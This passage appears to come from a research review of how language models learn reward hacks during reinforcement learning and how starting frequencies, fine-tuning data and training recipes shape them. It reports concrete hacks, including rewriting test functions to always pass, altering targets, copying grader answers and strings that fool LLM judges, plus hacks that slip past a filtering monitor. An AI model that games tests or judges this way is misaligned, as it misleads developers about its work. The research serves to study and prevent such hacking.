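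When answers were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores. The base models mostly needed more tokens. On problems where training had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models scored 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens. Where the base models already finished nearly all their answers, all 16 corresponding trained models were more reliable on physics.

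Net reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of these, Yang drew 56 more samples from the base model, which then solved 87 of the 121. Other apparent gains were differences in how the answer was written, or disappeared when the models tried again. Only 5 of the 144 (3.5%) held up as real physics that the base model had failed to produce.

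The definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never got right but left unfinished in at least one attempt. If the trained model solves one of these, the success counts as finishing or reliability. Counting all those problems as unsolved would raise the net reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points. The main physics set also contained only problems that another base model could sometimes solve, which limits how much reach it can show. On a harder, unfiltered set of 671 problems, net reach was still at most 1.8 points.

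### Evidence that training can go further

ProRL is the best-known attempt to extend the range of solutions a model can reach through much longer training. It combines GRPO with measures to keep the model exploring, including periodically resetting the reference model used in the KL penalty. Its second version trained for 3,000 steps. The original paper reported that the method expanded the set of problems the model could solve. Four of its authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which found a smaller effect.

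Part of the difference comes from formatting. The base model often gave usable answers in a form that the checker rejected, such as fractions written in LaTeX. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the answer extraction so that these answers were accepted. Even so, ProRL kept a clear advantage on a few tasks. On a puzzle called boxnet, it solved 49% of the problems after 16,384 attempts, while the base model solved 35%. ProRL's second version also accounts for two of the five physics solutions that Yang upheld.

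Experiments on combining skills pose a different challenge. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately and then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other. To examine when this works, Qu taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 new problems that required two to four operations in sequence, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

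Qu then trained all three models with GRPO, rewarding only fully correct solutions. Two didn't improve. The third, Gemma-3-1B, raised its single-attempt success rate from 0% to an average of 48%. Qu found that before training, Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for learning to begin, and what the model learned from them carried over to problems it hadn't solved in any observed attempt.

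A few supervised examples could make up for a lack of successful samples. After training on 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that had failed, solved 6% of problems on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning then raised that to 45%, and the share solved within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same pattern in algebra problems. After a model was trained on supervised examples with two linked parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning achieved nothing, although the model had all the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models trained on separate mathematical skills could rarely combine them.

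Other studies are more favourable. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of a model's solutions to arithmetic puzzles. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, using arrangements of operations that were new to it. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. However, average accuracy doesn't show whether the base model had been unable to reach a solution to any of those chains. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found improvement mainly on the first attempt, with similar results when more attempts were allowed.

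Much of this evidence is consistent once we account for each batch being sampled from the current model. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time, independently, so it produces the whole solution with a probability of one in a million. If easier tasks reward each step separately and training raises each success rate to 90%, the probability of the whole solution rises to 73%, even if no rollout during that training contained it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities in roughly this way, by improving subtasks that the model can already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a related argument for curricula, because without them the hardest problems give the model no reward to learn from.

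A base model's empirical support limits where training can start, but later batches can go beyond it. This seems to have happened only occasionally in the released models studied by Yang and by Wu and colleagues. Both studies cover models of at most 32 billion parameters, and neither shows how far much larger training runs can go.

### From correct answers to loopholes

None of these comparisons was designed to measure reward hacks, and their scores could count hacks as solutions. A question counts toward empirical support once the checker accepts one response, and Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances matter when there are thousands of attempts. Yue and colleagues regard passing all the unit tests as good evidence that a model has solved a programming problem, because it is unlikely to pass them by guessing, but a model that can read or edit the tests could pass them without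 solving the problem.

There are reasons to expect some hacks to be easier to reach than solutions to hard problems, but the studies above don't test this.

A hack can be short. If editing the test takes five unusual choices, each with a probability of 10%, the model makes all five once in 100,000 attempts. A difficult proof that takes 30 choices, each with a probability of 50%, appears about once in a billion attempts.

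There are also many ways to carry out a hack such as disabling a test, whereas Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume a single correct response. If 1,000 versions of the hack each have a probability of 10^-9, the model produces one of them once in a million attempts on average. Honest programs have many versions too, so the number of versions matters most when the task has very few correct answers.

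The biggest difference between hacks and correct solutions may be that one hack can work on every prompt. Suppose a run has 4.1 million rollouts spread evenly over 10,000 prompts, or about 410 for each. If the model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, the run has about a 0.04% chance of solving it. If all 10,000 problems were this hard, the run would produce about four correct solutions, each to a different problem. A hack that is equally rare but works on every prompt would also appear about four times, and all four would reinforce the same behavior.

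Whether four examples are enough depends on how well the trick generalizes to other problems through the shared parameters. In Qu's experiment, successes on six prompts generalized widely. When Yang trained a model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but its performance on 293 other hard problems didn't change. Editing a test seems closer to Qu's case, because the same action earns the reward each time, while a physics solution may be of little use on the next problem.

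In a small run of at most 60 updates, Yang tried five ways of teaching an 8-billion-parameter model how to set up physics problems. Yang could evaluate four of them, and none clearly helped on new problems. The fifth rewarded the model for the setup itself, and the model learned to game the scorer. This was a single run, but the model found the loophole with too little training to show any transfer of the intended knowledge.

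Many hacks won't be this easy to reach. Some require the model to find the scoring program and work out its weaknesses, which can take a long sequence of actions. Others exploit a bug that affects only a few prompts. Earlier training may also have made tampering unlikely. The test edit in the prime-counting example is short and general but very rare at the start, so developers have to measure a hack's probability rather than predict it from length and generality alone.

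Reward hacks can appear during training even if a large sample from the base model contains none. If a developer draws 8,192 responses and none is a hack, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a training run of 4.1 million rollouts would contain about 1,500 hacks even if training never made them more common.

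## How the starting model affects which hacks are learned

If sampling determines which hacks a model learns, changing how often the starting model produces each hack should change what the model learns, even when the reward stays the same. Researchers have tested this by comparing different models and by altering a single model before reinforcement learning. Altering a single model gives much stronger evidence, because separately built models usually also differ in size, architecture and training history.

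### A few hacks in the fine-tuning data

Khalifa and colleagues used both approaches in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment in which a model can solve the problem, change it, or rewrite the test. They first ran GRPO directly on eight publicly available Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic instead, although exploiting the loopholes would have given the same reward.

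Khalifa and colleagues then added a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the training traces, and the researchers kept every one that passed the test. Of the 15,599 traces they kept, about 1.2% (roughly 190) were hacks. The model hadn't been asked to hack, but when it couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the checking code.

After this fine-tuning, the models' hack rates were still close to zero. During reinforcement learning, the rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B also learned to hack, but hacked in fewer than 20% of rollouts. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and the experiments don't explain why.

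Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning changes many things besides the hack rate, so Khalifa and colleagues also ran a control. They removed the hacks from the dataset, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The hack rate stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. Both runs used the same network and reward, so each strategy had the same volume under random initialisation in both. That volume therefore can't explain why only one run ended in hacking.

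Another experiment trained each of three small models on three versions of a 2,000-trace dataset, with 5%, 10% and 20% hacks. The sharp rise in hacking came later for models trained on the 5% version. Llama-3.2-3B still ended with a hack rate of about 80% on all three versions. On the 5% version, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached 45% to 52% on the other two versions.

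The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data matters more than their number. The model hacked in fewer than 20% of rollouts after fine-tuning on 15,599 traces that included about 190 hacks, but in about 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 traces that included 100. This is consistent with fine-tuning moving a model's hack probability towards the share of hacks in its data, although the smaller dataset also contained fewer honest solutions.

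### Two models, two hacks

Khalifa and colleagues examined how two of their trained models hacked. The figures below are for responses in which the model always picks its most likely next token.

| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on o4-mini's traces | No | Yes |
| Hack rate after reinforcement learning | 60.7% | 96.3% |
| Share of hacks that alter the test file | 0% | 100% |
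| Share of hacks that change the target number | 100% | 0% |

In one problem, the models had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 7B model gave up and rewrote the checking function to always return "True". The 3B model calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target from 57 to 175.

Both hacks were available to both models and earned the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The fine-tuning data likely explains the 7B model's hack, since o4-mini's own hacks included rewriting the checking code. But the models also differ in size, and the researchers updated all the parameters of the 3B model while training only a small set of added parameters in the 7B model. The comparison therefore illustrates how the outcome can depend on the starting policy, but it doesn't show that the starting policy caused the difference.

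A controlled comparison would fine-tune two copies of one model. In the first copy's data, say, 1% of traces would rewrite the test. The second copy's data would be the same, except that those traces would change the target instead. Both copies would then go through identical reinforcement learning, with several random seeds each. If starting frequencies determine the outcome, each copy should usually learn the hack in its data. If one hack has some advantage of its own, such as a larger parameter volume, both copies should tend towards that hack.

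### Changing only the starting frequencies

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a second language model as the judge. Language-model judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of this kind and measured how often each of seven judges accepted each one.

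Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the dataset, so that every pattern had each share once. They then sampled 4,000 responses from each fine-tuned model on each set of problems to measure how often it produced each pattern.

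Their prediction uses a quantity they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses per training step:

exposure = 256 × (how often the model produces the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

where 256 is the number of responses in a step. A pattern that makes up 2% of responses, with a judge that accepts it 60% of the time, has an exposure of about 3.1.

At least one pattern took off in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often took off first in 6 of these runs, and the pattern the model produced most often did so in only 2. With one judge, the pattern with the highest acceptance rate took off first under one version of the dataset, but patterns with lower acceptance rates took off first under the other two, even though the judge, the network and the original model were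 the same.

Lyu and colleagues also ran a sharper test in which each dataset had only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would favour one pattern and one of its two factors would favour the other, and they recorded their prediction before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Pair | Pattern | Starting frequency | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Took off first? |
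|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | A lone opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| 3 | Claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 3 | A fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

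A second run of each pair had the same winner. The claim about theorems lost in the first pair but won in the third, with the same judge and the same acceptance rate. In the third pair, it was paired with a different alternative and was more than twice as common at the start as it had been in the first.

These results fit the earlier calculation with one logit per behaviour, in which a logit rises at a rate of p(r − J). Lyu and colleagues also tested a second score, which is almost the same expression: a pattern's starting frequency times the gap between its acceptance rate and the average acceptance rate, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, as in GRPO. This score also predicted the winner in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs, and it separated patterns that took off from those that didn't better than exposure did.

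The difference between the scores became clear when the researchers blocked one pattern by rule and repeated a run. Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in three of four such runs. In the fourth, it predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting model's answers overall. The notice never spread because it earned hardly more reward than an average response.

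This is the best evidence that starting frequencies cause the outcome, but its scope is narrow. All the runs used one small model for 300 steps, and the hacks were fixed strings that take no skill to produce. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would likely let through by accident. Exposure predicts only the first hack to take off, and Deng and colleagues found that hacking in their coding environments didn't always take over sooner when the starting hack rate was higher.

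### How rare a hack can be

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that no hack is too rare to spread. Its experiments tested an artificial hack on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. The model was prompted to write a story about an ancient forest, and the reward included a hidden bonus for using a particular word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 responses per step.

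| Rewarded word | Share of responses containing it at the start | Steps until half of responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarer words took longer, roughly as predicted by the earlier GRPO estimate of a time of about 2/√p₀. The full formula behind that estimate, scaled to match the 18 steps for "midnight", gives about 7 steps for "forgotten", 34 for "ocean", 41 for "copper" and 58 for "Tuesday". The actual times were longer, especially for "Tuesday". Limited sampling could cause some of the extra delay, because a word that appears in 0.16% of responses is usually absent from a batch of 128.

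The table doesn't test the claim for very rare hacks. All six frequencies are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect sampled 640 responses and found "Tuesday" in one. If so, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115. At the measured 0.16%, about 20 of the run's 12,800 responses would include the word even if training never made it more common. A one-in-a-million hack would have only a 1.3% chance of appearing at all in that many responses.

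The claim holds for exact gradients, but in a real run whether it holds depends on the number of rollouts. Prime Intellect also has a commercial interest in such experiments, because it provides computing power for training models and launched a programme of sponsored runs on its service in the same post.

A more realistic hack has also spread from a low starting rate. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses to programming problems where it could overwrite the function that tested its code. With 256 responses per step, that is about one attempt every four steps. Nobody had shown the model any hacks or told it about the loophole, but hacking rose sharply within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without countermeasures. The trained models then hacked on about 79% of evaluation problems.

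In Lyu and colleagues' control runs, which trained the model without adding patterns to its fine-tuning data, none of the 14 patterns took off within 300 steps. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model matched any of the patterns, or about one in 9,200. One control run produced just five matching responses out of 76,800. In the main runs where a pattern did take off, it had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

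A rough estimate from their fitted curve is that takeoff would have taken about 11,000 steps, even if the judge had accepted every matching response and all 14 patterns had counted as one. That is far beyond the data used to fit the curve, so the estimate could easily be off by a large factor. Still, it shows how "slow, but not safe", which is roughly Prime Intellect's position, can mean in practice that a hack never takes off during the run.

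A developer could compare a hack's starting rate with the planned number of rollouts, if they could measure a rate that low. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found such rates hard to measure in follow-up work on coding problems with built-in loopholes. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, produced two hacks in about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint of a fine-tuning run. Four types of hack didn't appear until much later.

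EleutherAI also tried to estimate these rates with importance weighting. The researchers started the model off with a few words of reasoning about how to cheat, let it continue, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, about 100,000 times lower than the directly measured rate of about 3 in 10,000. Most early hacks contained no reasoning about cheating, so the method missed them. The model had apparently produced them by accident while trying to solve the problem.

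### What honest attempts earn

A hack's growth also depends on how much the other responses earn. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect asked the 1B model for short texts that met visible requirements, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The hidden bonus was for using the word "silver". The runs differed in how they scored the visible requirements.

| How the visible requirements counted | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
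|---|---|---|
| All had to be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest was active | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all of them | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven of them | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking spread fastest when the model could not earn the visible reward, and almost as fast when every response already earned it in full. In both cases, all the responses score about the same on the visible task, so "silver" accounts for nearly all the difference in reward between them. When the model can still improve on the visible task, some of the difference comes from how well each response does the task, so the update also reinforces better task performance. This only delayed the hack, as "silver" still reached half of the responses within 100 steps in every run. Prime Intellect gives only one time for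 each setting, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

Prime Intellect tried to block the hack by adding a visible rule against using the letter "v", which "silver" contains, but the rule backfired. It made the intended task much harder because so many ordinary words contain a "v". The visible reward stopped improving, and the model turned to the hidden bonus.

Lyu and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite for easy tasks. They trained on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, a hack took off on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse happened in none.

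The rewards explain the difference. In Prime Intellect's runs, the bonus came on top of the visible reward, so a response with "silver" scored higher than an equally good one without it. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a correct answer and an accepted hack both earned 1. On easy problems, most responses earned 1, so a hack had little advantage over them. The judges that were easiest to fool accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and about 65% on easy ones. At those rates, GRPO gives an accepted hack on a hard problem about 2.6 times the advantage that it gives one on an easy problem.

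The prime-counting example works like Lyu and colleagues' runs, so two models that edit the test equally often can end up with different habits if only one of them can usually solve the problem.

### Knowing a hack and using it

A model can know how to hack without being likely to do so in training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce hacking with an early version of the same coding problem set, which had about 750 problems and 26 kinds of loophole. Disguised as something like a log or an error message, the researchers' hint in every problem could in principle let the model work out the loophole. They ran reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the method.

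The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the measured hack rate rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even the measured rate overstates the hacking, because some of the weak tests also passed honest attempts that had bugs.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded on about 35% of the problems. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still hacked about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find the new hacks, but GPT-OSS would produce them much more often in ordinary training. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low rate of unprompted hacking is related to its slow progress in reinforcement learning, although the Qwen model it fine-tuned was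 larger than the ones it had trained with rewards.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) mainly studies whether reward hacking leads to broader misbehaviour, but its method also bears on which models learn to hack. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, changed what four starting models knew by fine-tuning them on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to cheat on coding tests. One was to exit the program early with a signal that means success.

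After this fine-tuning, the models hacked very rarely without hints in the prompt, but the original models never did in the same test. During reinforcement learning, both models from the open Olmo family learned to hack in both of their runs, while GPT-OSS 20B and 120B did not. When Golechha and colleagues kept the documents and described the hacks in the prompt, all four models learned to hack, even though the prompt asked them not to.

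The contrast between the families has several possible causes. One is that the Olmo models had no post-training before they were given the documents, while OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models. The comparison runs closed the loopholes, so they don't show whether the Olmo models would have found them without the documents. GPT-OSS hacked readily after EleutherAI's worked examples but not after these documents. Examples of hacks may raise a model's hack rate more directly than descriptions do, but nobody has compared the two on the same model.

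The prompt matters in these experiments because it is part of the starting policy. Adding a hint changes the probability of each response without changing any parameters. A hint can also have the opposite of its intended effect. When Prime Intellect told its 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colours, "silver" took off at step 41 instead of step 64. The same instruction moved the takeoff from step 66 to step 53 in a 3B model. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made the word more likely, even though the instruction was to avoid them.

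### The DeepSeek comparison

Comparisons of released models cover much larger systems but are less controlled. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that use software tools, such as searching logs or speeding up a program. The tasks have honest solutions but also offer shortcuts. In one, a model could copy the answers from the grading system's files. In another, it could make up test results for a machine-learning model it had never trained.

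Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. V3's post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 used a shortcut in 0.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

Thaman also reports that R1-Zero had a higher rate in each of the four groups of tasks, but this adds little evidence. The stated sample sizes imply about 275 evaluations per model, so V3's overall rate corresponds to only one or two hacks, too few to support separate rates of 0.4% to 0.8% in all four groups. The overall gap between the models, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

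The comparison is observational, as Thaman acknowledges, because the whole post-training process differs between the two models. For instance, V3's supervised examples may have discouraged shortcuts, or R1-Zero's training may have rewarded them. The test also measures only what the models do after training, so it doesn't show which hacks, if any, earned reward during training.

Two models from the same pretraining run can hack at very different rates before any further training. If a developer started new reinforcement learning runs from both R1-Zero and V3 on tasks like these, R1-Zero would at first produce about 23 times as many hacks as V3.

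## How the course of training changes which hacks are learned

The gap between V3 and R1-Zero suggests that hacks will take over sooner in models that hack more often before training. The words in Prime Intellect's experiment roughly followed this rule, with rarer words taking longer to spread. But the rule often failed when Deng and colleagues tested it on a much larger collection of runs.

They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems, with one of their two loopholes open in each run. The collection has 325 runs across 33 training recipes, with more than 19.3 million rollouts in total. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Some models with a higher starting hack rate reached onset much later than models with a lower one. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times under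 different recipes.

This is consistent with the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, in which starting frequency and acceptance rate together predicted which hack won. Those hacks competed within a single run, so they all had the same prompts, learning rate and number of rollouts. Deng and colleagues compared separate runs, where any of these can differ.

### What the recipe changes

Prompt order can affect when hacking first appears, because a model can hack often on some problems and almost never on others. The test-rewriting environment has 992 problems, so a run that uses 16 per step takes 62 steps to go through them once. If the model hacks only on a quarter of the problems and those come last, the first hack can't appear until about step 47, regardless of the average hack rate.

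In these experiments, hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems, as developers often arrange it, than under many of the alternative orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

Hacking also started at an earlier training step when each prompt had more rollouts. If a model hacks once in 1,000 attempts at a problem, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of including a hack, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. But a step with groups of 64 uses four times as many rollouts as one with groups of 16, so hacking can start at an earlier step and still take more rollouts in total to appear.

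At least in the exact-gradient calculations, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the learning rate mostly changes how many steps training takes to reach a given point. Reducing the rate from 7 × 10^-5 to 3 × 10^-5, two of the values in these experiments, would make everything take 2.3 times as many steps, which can delay onset past the end of the run.

Even training runs with identical recipes can give different results. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten coding runs that differed only in random seed. Seven finished by passing at least 90% of the visible tests but only 1.7% of the full set, a clear sign of hacking. Two collapsed and passed nothing. The tenth counts as honest, but it had hardly learned anything, passing only 8% of the visible tests and none of the full set.

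### Simulating a run without the network

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict when hacking will begin under a training recipe that nobody has run yet. For each problem, it tracks the probability of a correct solution, of a hack, and of anything else.

1. Before training, the researchers sample the starting model on every problem, with 1,024 responses each for the test-rewriting loophole, and estimate the three probabilities. Suppose they are 20%, 1% and 79% for one problem.
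2. The simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step and draws random outcomes for each. A group of 16 might contain three correct solutions, one hack and 12 other responses.
3. Each correct solution or hack gets a weight that depends on its reward relative to the rest of its group, as in GRPO. If successes earn 1 and everything else earns 0, all four successes in this group get a weight of about 1.73.
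4. The weighted outcomes shift the logits for correct solutions and hacks on every problem, including problems outside the batch. Fitted numbers describe how strongly each behaviour on each problem affects the others, and how strongly it responds to them. If the combined effect raises the hack logit on a similar problem by 0.5, its hack probability goes from 1% to about 1.6%.
5. The simulator turns the logits back into probabilities and starts the next step.

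The fitted numbers are the ones that best reproduce the outcomes of some real reference runs. Because the draws are random, repeating the simulation gives a range of onset times.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model under one recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the 4B model, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe. As a benchmark, they used five of the real runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The table gives the average error of each method.

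| Recipe for the 4B model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
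| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The right-hand column shows how much chance matters, since five real runs missed the median of five more runs of the same recipe by nearly a quarter on average. SimHack also ranked the recipes from earliest to latest onset better than the real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. All eight recipes began with the same 4B model, so its overall starting hack rate couldn't be used to rank them.

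The two perfect scores are probably an artefact. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches onset, and most runs at the lower learning rate may never have reached it. Excluding the runs at that learning rate, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

SimHack makes its predictions from sampled behaviour, without measuring parameter volumes. The values fitted on one network also worked on another with nearly seven times as many parameters. These values may still reflect something about parameter space, since an update on one problem affects other problems through the parameters they share.

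The predictions were good enough to help choose prompt orders. Deng and colleagues designed new orders, picked four that looked promising in simulation, and trained real models with them. Hacking onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the rate of honest, correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

The simulator forecasts when a known type of hack will take over on a pool of problems that already appears in the reference runs. It does not predict which hacks a model will learn. The initial sample also limits its forecasts. A hack that never appears in 1,024 responses to a problem could still have a true rate of almost 0.3% on that problem, and the simulator has to assume some small positive rate for it.

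### How hacking spreads between prompts

Deng and colleagues also used the fitted effects in SimHack to rank problems by how likely they are to spread hacking to others. The sample responses they looked at from the top three problems were all shortcuts. One, for a problem about the minimum number of steps needed to produce n letters, returned 0 when n was 1 and n otherwise.

In the environment with visible example tests, responses that pass only the examples are often ordinary wrong programs, and clear hard-coding is much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate training, probably because the same trick works on many problems.

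A hack can spread even when no update reinforces it. The LessWrong post *Steering RL Training* describes experiments with a similar test-rewriting loophole, in which a perfect monitor removed every successful hack from the updates. The hack rate still rose from about zero to 0.9%. The monitor let through responses that solved the problem correctly but also supplied their own test function, and those became more common. A model with that habit can end up hacking when it gets a problem wrong. Penalising the hacks instead of removing them kept the rate near zero.

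Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for this kind of spread. Let q be the share of hacks among all rewarded responses. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the averages of ∇ log π_θ(y) over honest solutions, hacks and failures respectively. Under the exact policy gradient, q grows whenever

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the change that makes honest solutions more likely than failures also makes hacks more likely than honest solutions. For example, if honest solutions tend to be shorter than failures, and hard-coded answers are shorter still, a model that learns to write shorter programs also becomes more likely to hard-code answers.

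If honest solutions, hacks and failures each have a separate logit, the first term is −1 and the squared length is 2. The condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0, so the hacks' share of the rewarded responses, q, grows only if it is already more than half. In the prime-counting example, q starts at about 1/21, so it falls, as it did in the earlier calculation.

With shared parameters, the threshold can be anywhere. Suppose the squared length is still 2 but the first term is +0.1. The left-hand side is then about 0.195, and the share of hacks grows from the same starting point of one in 21. That share can therefore grow in one model and shrink in another with the same starting rates. All three averages also change as the parameters change, so a model can satisfy the condition at one stage of training and not at another. The derivation leaves out sampling noise and assumes that the checker accepts every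 correct solution.

### Estimating a rare hack's rate before training

Whether training encounters a very rare hack is a matter of chance. The runs in Deng and colleagues' collection average about 59,000 rollouts. By the earlier formula, a hack with a constant probability of 10^-5 per rollout would appear at least once in about 45% of runs of that size, and a hack with a probability of 10^-6 in about 6%. A developer would need several hundred thousand samples from the starting model to tell these two cases apart in advance. With 300,000 samples, the expected number of hacks is 3 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

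Someone also has to recognise the hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of the prompts, responses, rewards and parameters looks the same whether every rewarded response is correct or some are hacks, unless it includes extra information about correctness. Adding more rollouts scored by the same checker doesn't change this.

Importance weighting could in principle reduce the compute needed to measure rare hacks, but when EleutherAI tried it on GPT-OSS-20B, it badly underestimated the hack rates early in training. The researchers got the opening words by fine-tuning a copy of the model on examples of hacks that included no reasoning, then having the copy write reasoning anyway. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings led to a hack about 4% of the time.

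The study used supervised fine-tuning on examples of hacks, which made hacking rise predictably. It therefore tests the measurement and doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have found these hacks. The table compares the weighted estimates with the rates EleutherAI found by sampling the model directly.

| Checkpoint | Importance-weighted estimate | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^-9 | 2.9 × 10^-4 |
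| 6 | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^-3 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10^-8 | 4.5 × 10^-3 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-2 |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10^-2 | 6.6 × 10^-2 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

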